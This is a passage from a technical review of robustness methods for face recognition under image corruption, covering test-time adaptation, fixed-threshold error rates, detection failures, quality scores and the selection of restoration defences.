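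Skipping uncertain images reduces the risk of harm but does not remove it. Cho and colleagues found that only 11.85% of ImageNet-C images fall below the usual entropy limit, but EATA still raised the accuracy of their group-normalised network from 30.6% to 45.4%, whereas Tent lowered it. SAR did well on most corruptions but scored only 6.2% on fog, compared with 33.6% without adaptation.

Resetting the network limits how long damage can last. SAR restores the original parameters when the average entropy becomes unusually low, since a collapsed classifier makes very confident predictions. OriTTA periodically classifies the images in its memory and resets if more than a quarter of them receive the same label. Face networks would need a test that doesn't rely on classes. For example, the system could periodically embed a fixed set of photographs of different people and reset the network if the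 distances between the embeddings shrink.

Niu and colleagues describe another warning sign that needs no classes. They measure how strongly the dimensions of the features are correlated with one another:

R = 1/(D − 1) · Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²,

where D is the number of dimensions and C_ij is the correlation between dimensions i and j over a batch. In their tests, R stayed stable while adaptation was working and rose steeply when the network collapsed. A face network could calculate it directly from its embeddings. But a batch of very similar images might also give a high value, so the system would need images of varied people to tell a damaged network from a long video of one person. Seo and colleagues did not test resets or any warning sign of this kind.

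### Answers that arrive too late

In most experiments, the next batch arrives only after adaptation finishes, but a camera keeps producing images while the model adapts. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured the effect of this delay on ImageNet-C at level 5, using a ResNet50, batches of 64 images and a desktop graphics card.

Without adaptation, the network took 38.7 milliseconds per batch. Using new statistics increased this to 41.1 milliseconds, Tent to 97.1, and SAR, which calculates its updates twice, to 195.2. With Tent, the answer for the current batch was still ready after about 41 milliseconds, but updating the network took the remaining time and delayed the next batch.

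In one test, new batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, just slowly enough for the unadapted network to process them all. A slower method had to skip some. Counting every skipped image as an error, the useful accuracy is

useful accuracy = share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches.

| Method | Batches processed (%) | Accuracy on processed batches (%) | Useful accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
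| No adaptation | 100.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| New statistics only | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 41.2 | 40.3 | 16.6 |
| SAR | 20.6 | 37.6 | 7.8 |

Tent was the most accurate of these methods on the batches it processed, but it skipped so many that the system would have done better without adaptation. Using new statistics was somewhat less accurate but kept almost all of the speed. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the methods ranked almost the same as in a test without time limits. The delay therefore matters mainly for systems that run close to full capacity, such as a server that handles many cameras. Skipping a batch also does less harm if the same face appears in the next frame.

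An operator might try to save time by adapting briefly and then freezing the network. Sreeram and colleagues tested this with a one-second limit on extra computing time. Tent reached the limit after about 18 of the 781 batches, and its accuracy on the remaining images was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute the failure to the running statistics, which were computed from too few images to be reliable when the network froze. SHOT-IM, which keeps the original running statistics, was 32.2% accurate after freezing. A face network with running statistics could fail the same way, so an operator would need to check a newly frozen network on pairs of faces whose identities are known before using it. Seo and colleagues call their method lightweight but did not test it under a time limit.

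For a door or a phone, collecting the batch may take much longer than the calculation. If one visitor arrives every ten seconds, a batch of 48 takes eight minutes to fill. To avoid that wait, the system would have to process each visitor's image using statistics from earlier visitors, then update those statistics afterwards. This helps only if the corruption changes little between visitors.

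## Fixed thresholds, undetected faces and real images

Most benchmark tests are easier than the conditions a deployed system meets. They use a new threshold for each corruption, faces that have already been detected and aligned, and artificial corruption, which they often apply to both images of a pair. Each of these choices can change how much a defence seems to help.

### One threshold for all conditions

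Operators normally fix the threshold in advance to keep the false match rate below a target. Seo and colleagues used the LFW protocol, which re-tunes the threshold, so their accuracy gains don't show what adaptation would do at a fixed one. But they report the mean and standard deviation of the distances, which is enough to estimate this.

If the distances in a group follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, a threshold t accepts

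share accepted = Φ((t − m)/s),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Take t = 0.70 as an illustration. On clean images from CPLFW, the collection with large differences in pose, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 76% for genuine pairs and about one in 100,000 for impostor pairs. A strict system might plausibly use such a threshold. Seo and colleagues give no clean distances for their Korean photographs, to which the rest of the calculation applies.

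Under level 5 low contrast, the mean distance before adaptation is 0.110 for genuine pairs and 0.122 for impostor pairs. The threshold lies almost seven standard deviations above both means, so the system accepts practically everyone. After adaptation, the means are 0.751 and 0.897 and the standard deviations 0.110 and 0.082, which gives

genuine pairs accepted = Φ((0.70 − 0.751)/0.110) = Φ(−0.46) = 32%,

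impostor pairs accepted = Φ((0.70 − 0.897)/0.082) = Φ(−2.40) = 0.8%.

The same calculation for other level 5 corruptions gives the following rates.

| Corruption | Genuine pairs accepted, before → after (%) | Impostor pairs accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 100 → 32 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 99 → 21 | 97 → 0.6 |
| Speckle noise | 91 → 35 | 75 → 0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 98 → 33 | 89 → 9 |
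| Frost | 52 → 42 | 1.9 → 0.3 |
| Pixelation | 82 → 88 | 5 → 15 |
| Zoom blur | 96 → 96 | 16 → 25 |

Under low contrast, the system accepts everybody without adaptation. With adaptation, at the fixed threshold, it rejects two thirds of genuine users and still accepts about one impostor in 120. This is far safer, but a weaker recovery than the 23-point gain in accuracy suggests. Reaching the measured accuracy of 78% would require a threshold of about 0.82, at which the system would accept 17% of impostors. If an operator re-tuned the threshold to a false match rate of 0.1%, the system would accept only about 16% of genuine pairs.

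On pixelated images, adaptation lowers accuracy by only half a point but triples the false match rate at this threshold. With defocus blur, adaptation makes the network slightly worse at telling people apart but sharply reduces false matches.

These percentages are estimates, and the smallest are the least reliable because they depend on the tails of the distributions. All of the percentages also depend on the threshold. At 0.60, the system would accept about 8% of genuine pairs and 0.01% of impostor pairs after adapting to low contrast.

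### A clean template and a poor probe

The calculation applies to pairs in which both images have the same corruption, as they appear to in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues. Seo and colleagues don't say whether they corrupted one or both images in a pair, but their distances leave little doubt that both had low contrast. A distance of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about 28°. If only the probe had low contrast, its embedding would have to lie within about 28° of the clean embeddings of many different people. Those clean embeddings would then be at most about 57° apart, but they are usually about 90° apart.

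At a border gate or in a police search of a mugshot gallery, only the probe image is of poor quality. The simple model from the start of the report predicts that the system will then fail by rejecting people it should recognise.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested this case by searching galleries of clean mugshots with degraded probe images. They used ten AdaFace networks that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The main gallery held two images of each of 12,926 people.

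They set one threshold on clean probes, at a similarity of 0.495, where the two kinds of error were equally common. They compared it with a threshold re-tuned for each kind of probe, which a real operator could not do without knowing who was enrolled. The table gives the share of searches whose best score passed the threshold.

| Probe | Enrolled people, fixed threshold (%) | Strangers, fixed threshold (%) | Enrolled people, re-tuned (%) | Strangers, re-tuned (%) |
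|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian blur (standard deviation 4) | 33.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 9.0 |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0 | 0.0 | 89.5 | 10.8 |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 34.9 |

At the fixed threshold, the system misses two thirds of enrolled people under moderate blur and nearly all at 14 × 14 pixels. False matches almost disappear, as the simple model predicts. An evaluation that re-tunes the threshold would give about 91% accuracy for the blurred probes, but a deployed system, which keeps its threshold fixed, would recognise only a third of enrolled people.

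Lowering the threshold recovers 87% of the searches lost to blur, but the share of strangers who pass rises from almost zero to 9%. The trade-off is worse at 14 × 14 pixels. At that size, even when the person was enrolled and the score passed the re-tuned threshold, the best match was the right person in only 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the gallery.

Enrolling four photographs per person instead of one raised the share of enrolled people accepted under blur at the fixed threshold from 22.6% to 45.3%, without any change to the networks. Presumably, with four photographs, at least one was more likely to resemble the probe closely.

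Pangelinan and colleagues propose replacing the threshold with a rule that accepts a probe only if all ten networks rank the same person first. At 14 × 14 pixels and with two images per person, the rule accepted 33% of enrolled people and 1.6% of strangers. When it accepted enrolled people, it identified them correctly at least 97% of the time. However, the rule needs ten networks, and on clean probes it accepted about 6% of strangers, compared with 0.2% for the fixed threshold. The experiment used only good photographs of Black men, degraded artificially.

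Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, obtained a similar result with computer-generated faces. They searched for altered faces in a gallery of 167 unaltered ones, using ArcFace and its developers' recommended threshold. Misses increased with blur and low resolution, while false positives were most common near the original image quality. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Low contrast, however, could also produce many false positives, so corrupting only one of the two compared images does not always cause only rejections. The test was made easier by using an edited copy of the gallery image as each enrolled person's probe, rather than a second photograph.

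Error rates in that experiment were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, also matched poor-quality probe images to a gallery of good photographs. They found a much larger difference between men and women than between African-American and Caucasian people when blur was strong or resolution was low. They warn that accuracy can collapse in this setting.

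Replacing the similarity score with other information from the search may not solve the problem. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) presents a classifier that uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs to predict whether the person in the probe is enrolled. It was very accurate with mugshot-quality probes, but with FaceNet embeddings and low-resolution probes its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

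The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested more than 100 face recognition algorithms. According to Pangelinan and colleagues, NIST reports false positives and misses over a range of thresholds without prescribing one. Operators can therefore look up the miss rate at the false positive rate they can tolerate, which LFW accuracy does not show. NIST's tests of image quality use Gaussian blur with standard deviations from 1 to 7, so the blur in the table above is in the middle of that range. Its identification gallery holds about 12 million people, nearly a thousand times as many as the mugshot gallery. A stranger is more likely to resemble someone in a gallery that large, so the threshold may have to be stricter, which would increase misses on poor-quality probes.

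### When the system finds no face

Kang and colleagues gave the open networks faces that were already aligned, but the three commercial services they tested, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, had to detect the faces first. All three detected a face in every clean image, so the tight crops alone did not cause detection failures.

The table gives the share of corrupted samples that each service rejected because it found no face, averaged over the five severity levels. The last two columns show Tencent's accuracy on the samples it accepted and on all samples, with rejections counted as errors.

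| Corruption | Aliyun, rejected (%) | iFLYTEK, rejected (%) | Tencent, rejected (%) | Tencent, accuracy on accepted (%) | Tencent, accuracy on all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100.0 | 99.0 | 86.0 | 66.6 | 9.3 |
| Shot noise | 93.7 | 84.8 | 63.1 | 93.6 | 34.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.0 | 71.8 | 48.9 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| Random occlusion | 39.9 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 98.8 | 58.9 |
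| Frost | 62.8 | 40.0 | 19.4 | 98.0 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 44.3 | 7.4 | 17.1 | 97.6 | 80.9 |
| Defocus blur | 9.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| Low contrast | 35.0 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| JPEG compression | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

Tencent's service did best overall. Across the 20 corruptions, it averaged 96.6% accuracy on the samples it accepted and 78.6% on all samples. The paper's average for accepted samples, 96.7%, also includes the clean images. Aliyun's service was right on 99.2% of the samples it accepted, excluding salt-and-pepper noise, where it accepted none. But it rejected so many samples that its accuracy on all of them was only 64.3%.

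High accuracy on accepted samples is partly due to selection, because the faces that a detector finds under noise are probably the less damaged ones. These figures are therefore not comparable with the open networks' results on every image. Kang and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each dataset, which gave the services the same advantage as the open networks.

Counting every rejection as an error understates how well a door lock performs, because a lock that detects no face stays shut and so correctly keeps impostors out. If rejections were equally common among genuine and impostor pairs, about half of the pairs rejected under Gaussian noise would be impostors, and counting those as correct would raise Tencent's accuracy on all samples from 49% to about 73%. A genuine user can also often try again, but an investigator with a single surveillance image cannot.

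The rejection rates may also overstate the problem when the template is clean and only the probe is corrupted. Kang and colleagues describe Tencent's 48.9% as a share of images, but their calculation of overall accuracy makes sense only if it is a share of pairs. If a pair fails when the detector misses either face, and the two failures are independent, a 48.9% rate for pairs means the detector would still reject about 28% of noisy probes before recognition began.

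Noise mainly stops the detector from finding faces, while defocus blur usually leaves detection working but damages recognition. Neither augmentation nor test-time adaptation of the recognition network can help with a face that the detector misses, because that face never reaches the network. Removing noise from the whole photograph before detection might help, but none of the face recognition studies cited here measured whether restoration reduces rejections. Kang and colleagues tested their restorers on faces that were already aligned.

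Some systems can continue without a detected face. Cuellar and colleagues switched off the rule that stops their software when detection fails, so that it would compute an embedding for every image. They acknowledge that this may reduce accuracy.

A detector can also find a face but locate it slightly inaccurately. When Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues misaligned the faces in IJB-C, the damage to recognition depended heavily on how strict the system was about accepting a match. The table shows the share of genuine pairs accepted by networks trained without their defence.

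| False match rate (%) | ArcFace, aligned (%) | ArcFace, misaligned (%) | AdaFace, aligned (%) | AdaFace, misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 88.1 |
| 0.1 | 97.9 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 57.7 |
| 0.01 | 96.8 | 68.9 | 97.1 | 19.1 |
| 0.001 | 95.3 | 16.2 | 95.3 | 2.2 |

Misalignment lowers ArcFace's score by 7 points at a false match rate of one in 100, and by 79 points at one in 100,000. A test like LFW has only 3,000 impostor pairs, too few to measure the lower rate, so it could miss most of this loss. These figures hold the false match rate constant, which normally requires a new threshold for the misaligned faces, so they don't show what would happen with one fixed threshold.

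### Synthetic gains and real images

Real surveillance images combine low resolution with compression, pose, poor light and detection errors, and they have no clean versions to compare with. A synthetic test is useful only if methods that do well on it also do well on real images. Several of the training methods described earlier have results on both synthetic and real images. The table gives synthetic gains in accuracy or in genuine pairs accepted, and gains on TinyFace, the collection of tiny real faces, in rank-1 rate.

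| Training method | Synthetic test | Synthetic gain (points) | Gain on TinyFace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images reduced to 56 pixels | One image of each pair shrunk | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Images reduced to 28 pixels | One image of each pair shrunk | +1.8 | −2.5 |
| Misalignment (ARoFace) | LFW at 16 × 16 pixels | −0.3 | +3.5 |
| Misalignment, warping and low resolution (DArFace) | LFW at 16 × 16 pixels | +3.4 | +5.0 |
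| Simulated turbulence with distillation | Distorted CelebA | +2.3 | +0.3 |

In these five cases, the size of the gain on synthetic images barely predicts the size of the gain on real ones, and in two of them the signs differ. Someone choosing a method by its score on shrunken photographs would have preferred training at 28 pixels, which made TinyFace results worse with the standard alignment, and rejected ARoFace, which improved them. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The last comparison is also unfair to the turbulence method, because its TinyFace baseline already used augmentation, unlike its CelebA baseline.

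A synthetic test is a better guide to performance on real images when it imitates a fault those images have. With ARoFace, ArcFace gained 15.6 points on artificially misaligned IJB-C images and 3.7 points on the real images in TinyFace. Both results improved, but the gain on TinyFace was much smaller, probably because misalignment is only one of the faults in its images.

A method's gain on one collection of real images doesn't reliably predict its gain on another. In searches between surveillance images from IJB-S, ARoFace added 3.8 points to AdaFace trained on WebFace12M and 0.8 to ArcFace trained on WebFace4M. On TinyFace, it added 1.7 points to the same AdaFace model and 2.7 to the ArcFace model.

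Rank-1 rates also leave out the threshold, which makes a large difference on real surveillance images. When ArcFace trained on WebFace4M compared video frames with several good photographs of each person, it ranked the right person first in 70.3% of searches, but its success rate fell to 56.9% with a threshold that allowed a false hit in 1% of searches. When both sides came from surveillance video, adding the threshold lowered the rate from 32.1% to 5.3%. ARoFace raised the two thresholded rates to 58.1% and 6.8%, so the system still failed in more than nine out of ten searches between surveillance images.

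The evidence on restoration is thinner but similar. Restoration helped with simulated turbulence and gave mixed results on BRIAR's long-range videos, although the restorers and recognition networks also differed. There is no comparison between synthetic and real corruption for test-time adaptation of face networks, because Seo and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic corruption.

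## Deciding when to apply a defence and which to combine

Most defences help with some images and harm others. For example, GFPGAN improves recognition of noisy faces but worsens recognition of blurred ones, and test-time adaptation often lowers accuracy on mildly corrupted images. A system that receives a mixture of images therefore has to decide for each image or batch whether to apply a defence.

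### When selection pays

Suppose that a share π of all images have the corruption that a defence repairs, and that the defence raises accuracy on them by G and lowers it on all other images by L. A detector selects a share t of the corrupted images and, by mistake, a share f of the others. Applying the defence to the selected images changes overall accuracy by

π · t · G − (1 − π) · f · L,

so it is worth doing only if this is positive.

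Even with a good detector, restoring only the probes flagged as noisy can lower overall accuracy when noise is rare. Suppose restoration raises accuracy by 10 points on noisy probes and lowers it by 2 points on clear ones. If 50 of 1,000 probes are noisy, restoring every probe gains 5 correct decisions and loses 19. If a detector catches 90% of the noisy probes and wrongly flags 5% of the clear ones, restoring only the flagged probes gains 4.5 correct decisions and loses about 1. But if only 10 probes in 1,000 are noisy, using the same detector gains 0.9 and loses 0.99. The break-even point is about 11 noisy probes in 1,000.

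The operator should measure G and L on the images that the detector selects, since clear photographs that the detector misclassifies as noisy may respond to restoration differently from average clear photographs. If a false match does more harm than a false rejection, the operator also has to weight the two errors before adding them.

### Quality scores

Face image quality assessment estimates how useful an image is for recognition. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 distinguishes a unified quality score, which rates the whole image, from component measures, which rate one aspect each (*FaceOracle*, 2025). Some components concern the capture, such as uneven lighting or overexposure, and others concern the person, such as pose or an open mouth.

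CR-FIQA is a widely used unified quality score. According to *Radial Distortion in Face Images* (2025), it is based on how close a training image's embedding is to the centre of its own identity and to the nearest centre of another identity. Images that are easy to classify by this measure tend to be of good quality.

OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) is the reference implementation of the ISO standard. According to *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* (Busch, 2025), it takes its unified score from MagFace, a network trained so that the length of an embedding reflects image quality. OFIQ detects the face, finds 98 landmarks and aligns the image before it computes its measures, so severe corruption could cause the quality check to fail as well as the recognition.

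The embedding length of an ordinary recognition network requires no extra computation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between embedding length and a score based on BRISQUE, a general measure of picture quality. *FunFace* (2026) finds that BRISQUE is a poor guide to recognition. In its tests, discarding the images with the worst BRISQUE scores raised the false non-match rate on the remaining images, whereas discarding by CR-FIQA lowered it. Agreement with BRISQUE therefore does not show that embedding length predicts recognition errors.

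*TransFIRA+* (2026) points out that MagFace and CR-FIQA are tied to particular networks and training objectives. An operator who uses a different recognition network would need to check that their scores still predict that network's errors.

### Error-versus-discard curves

Researchers usually test a quality score with an error-versus-discard curve. They fix the threshold, discard a growing share of the images, starting with the lowest scores, and calculate the false non-match rate on the rest. If the score is useful, the curve falls steeply.

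*NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) uses eight genuine pairs to illustrate how discarding low-quality images changes the false non-match rate. In order of falling quality, the results are match, match, failure, match, match, failure, match, failure. The rate starts at 3 in 8 (37.5%). Discarding the worst image lowers it to 2 in 7 (29%). Discarding the next one raises it to 2 in 6 (33%), because that image would have matched, and discarding a third lowers it to 1 in 5 (20%). A perfect quality score would have ranked the three failures lowest, so discarding those three images would have reduced the rate to zero.

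NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* runs this test on border-crossing photographs, comparing those taken on arrival with good visa-style portraits. It sets the threshold so that 15 accurate recognition algorithms have a false non-match rate of 1%. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports that in the August 2025 round, discarding the 5% of images that its algorithm rated worst lowered the rate to 0.30%. Daon is describing its own product, but the trade publication Biometric Update's *Daon Pixel in image quality pole positions* also reports that Daon's algorithm had the lowest error in this comparison.

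Out of 10,000 genuine comparisons, 100 would fail if the system discarded no images. If it discards 500 images, about 28 failures remain among the other 9,500. The discarded images therefore include about 72 that would have failed and 428 that would have matched, or roughly six good images for every failure avoided. This was the best result among 56 algorithms in this scenario. Yang reports that quality algorithms do worse on photographs from self-service kiosks, where pose, lighting and background vary more.

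Researchers often compare scores by the area under the curve up to a fixed discard rate, typically 20% according to *FROQ* (2025). *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) uses 30% and presents a score whose area is 6% to 25% smaller than CR-FIQA's on four face collections. This comparison favours the new score because the comparison uses embeddings from the network that the score was trained with.

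These curves show how well a score predicts failure, but not whether a defence would prevent it. A face turned to the side and a noisy face can both score badly, but removing noise would help only the noisy one. A direct test would restore the lowest-scoring images instead of discarding them and measure the change in accuracy. None of the face recognition studies cited here reports a curve from such a test.

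### Detecting the type of corruption

Choosing a repair requires some information about what is wrong with the image. *Robust-GCD* (2026), which does not deal with faces, uses a very simple detector. It applies a Laplacian filter, which responds to fine detail, and calculates the variance v of the response. It then compares log v with the values for clean images:

z = (log v − median)/MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. The method treats an image as probably corrupted if z is further than about 3 from zero in either direction.

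Keeping the sign of z would roughly indicate the type of corruption. The contrast corruption multiplies v by c², which reduces v to 1/400 of its original value at the most severe setting. Blur also lowers v, while Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds about 20σ² with the usual 3 × 3 Laplacian filter. A high z therefore suggests noise, which restoration often repairs, and a low z suggests blur or low contrast, which restoration often makes worse. But an image that is both blurred and noisy could have an ordinary v and escape detection. OFIQ's sharpness measure also starts from a Laplacian filter, so noise might register as detail there too, although a trained classifier then processes the filter's output.

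A classifier can be trained to recognise mixtures of corruptions. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026), which is aimed at smart glasses, trains one on 945 mixtures, using a description of each image's frequencies. The recognition model can then be adapted to the predicted mixture. The experiment does not cover unfamiliar corruption or faces, because all of the test mixtures also occurred in training and the photographs show objects. Kang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a general vision-language model, could name some corruptions in face images, but they give only examples, without an error rate.

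### Choosing a defence for each corruption

Kang's team proposes "adaptive defense orchestration", in which a system detects the corruption and selects a suitable defence. They did not test the idea, and none of the later face studies cited here fully implements it. Their published results allow an estimate of how much it could help.

The table gives the change in accuracy under three policies, averaged over the 19 networks, assuming a perfect detector and equal numbers of images with each of the 20 corruptions.

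| Restorer | Restore every image (points) | Restore only noisy images (points) | Restore only where the average gain is positive (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | +2.63 | +2.79 | +2.98 |
| CodeFormer | +2.25 | +2.67 | +2.80 |
| DiffBIR | −0.05 | +1.77 | +1.85 |

Choosing the best of the three restorers for each corruption would gain 3.09 points. Perfect selection adds less than half a point over using GFPGAN on everything, although it makes DiffBIR helpful rather than useless. Selection matters more than this benchmark suggests, because a quarter of the benchmark's corruptions are noise and it contains no clean images. These estimates are optimistic in one respect, since the same results are used to choose the policy and to measure it.

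The best choice also depends on the recognition network. TopoFR gains 3.52 points when GFPGAN restores every image but only 3.36 when it restores just the noisy ones, because restoration also helps TopoFR with frost and facial distortion. GFPGAN lowers AdaFace's accuracy even on noisy images, so the best policy with AdaFace is never to use it.

A system with AdaFace could instead switch networks. On LFW-C, using ArcFace for the five kinds of noise and AdaFace for everything else would raise average accuracy from 95.2% to about 96.2%. Adding FaceNet for defocus and motion blur would raise it to about 96.6%. But embeddings from different networks are not comparable, so the operator would have to store a template of every person for each network and set a separate threshold for each network. Even with one network, restored and unrestored probes may have different distances to their templates,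 so a single threshold could give them different false match rates.

The closest test on faces is a simpler one by Guo and colleagues. Their system skips restoration for videos that a classifier labels as clean, and it missed fewer enrolled people than restoring every video or restoring none.

Another approach is to reduce the harm a restorer does to good images. *Joint Face Image Restoration and Frontalization for Recognition* (2021) shows examples in which its restorer returns clear faces almost unchanged. *STAR-FER* (2026) restores only selected regions of a face and leaves the other pixels unchanged, though it is built to recognise expressions. Neither result shows how much identity information survives, but both methods would make a wrong decision by the detector less harmful.

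### Asking for another photograph

A system can also reject a poor image and ask for a new one, which can provide evidence of the person's identity that restoration cannot. NIST suggests using low quality scores to trigger a new capture or a switch to another form of identification, such as fingerprints.

Component measures help here because they can identify what the person needs to change. In Yang's passport example, the software detects a turned head, an open mouth, a busy background and glasses, and gives an instruction for each. Busch likewise argues that people need to know what went wrong. As of July 2025, however, OFIQ had no measure of motion blur, so it could not specifically prompt someone to hold still.

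Asking for another photograph mostly inconveniences people whose first one would have worked. In Daon's result, the system would ask about 4.3% of genuine users for another photograph unnecessarily, to catch the 0.7% who would otherwise have failed. At a staffed gate this may mean a few seconds' delay, but at an unattended door it could lock someone out. Retaking the photograph also helps only if the problem is temporary, such as a shaking hand, and not if it is a dirty lens or fog. Busch lists differences in quality scores between skin tones as an open research question, so some groups might face more rejections than others.

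Investigators working from recorded footage can't recapture the image, but they can choose a clearer frame from the same video or give better frames more weight when they combine embeddings. If they have only one poor image, they can try to restore it or decide that it is not good enough to search with. They should make that decision from the original image, because a restored face can look sharp, and probably score well, while showing the wrong person.

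### Do combined defences add up?

Training on altered images and adapting at test time can both help the same network. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on ImageNet-C after training it with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through randomly altered networks. Computing new batch normalisation statistics lowered its error score from 53.6 to 45.4. The same step improved an ordinary ResNet50 by 14.5 points, so the gains from training and adaptation overlapped, but the 8.2-point improvement was still more than half as large.

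This result concerns photographs of objects, and none of the face studies cited here repeats it. Face networks trained with strong augmentation might gain less, because they have less accuracy to recover.

The best evidence on face restoration comes from Guo's experiment with different training data. Adding real low-quality images and their restored versions to the training set raised the acceptance rate for genuine pairs by 6.2 percentage points, and also restoring the test videos added only 0.3. The benefits of the two defences overlap almost completely, so an operator who can retrain the network gains little from also running a restorer.

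No face study cited here combines restoration with test-time adaptation. A system that restored only some images would probably need separate normalisation statistics for restored and unrestored ones.

### Averaging original and restored embeddings

Instead of choosing between the original image and the restored one, a system could embed both and average the results:

z = (1 − w) · z_original + w · z_restored,

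with both embeddings scaled to length 1 and w setting the weight of the restored image. The original would limit the damage from invented details, and the restored version would reduce the effect of noise.

How much this helps depends on whether the two embeddings make different errors. Suppose their errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. With equal weights, the variance of the averaged error is

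(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρ s₁s₂)/4.

Averaging the original and restored embeddings halves the error variance if their errors are equally large and uncorrelated. But both embeddings come from the same pixels, so their errors are probably correlated, and at a correlation of ρ = 0.8 the variance falls by only 10%. If the restored embedding's errors are twice as large as the original's, averaging at ρ = 0.8 roughly doubles the variance compared with using the original alone. The weight w would therefore have to depend on the corruption and the recognition network, so a detector would still be needed.

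None of the face studies cited here tests this on noisy or blurred images. The closest result is for head pose, where Jung and colleagues gained less than a point on average by combining embeddings of real and generated faces.
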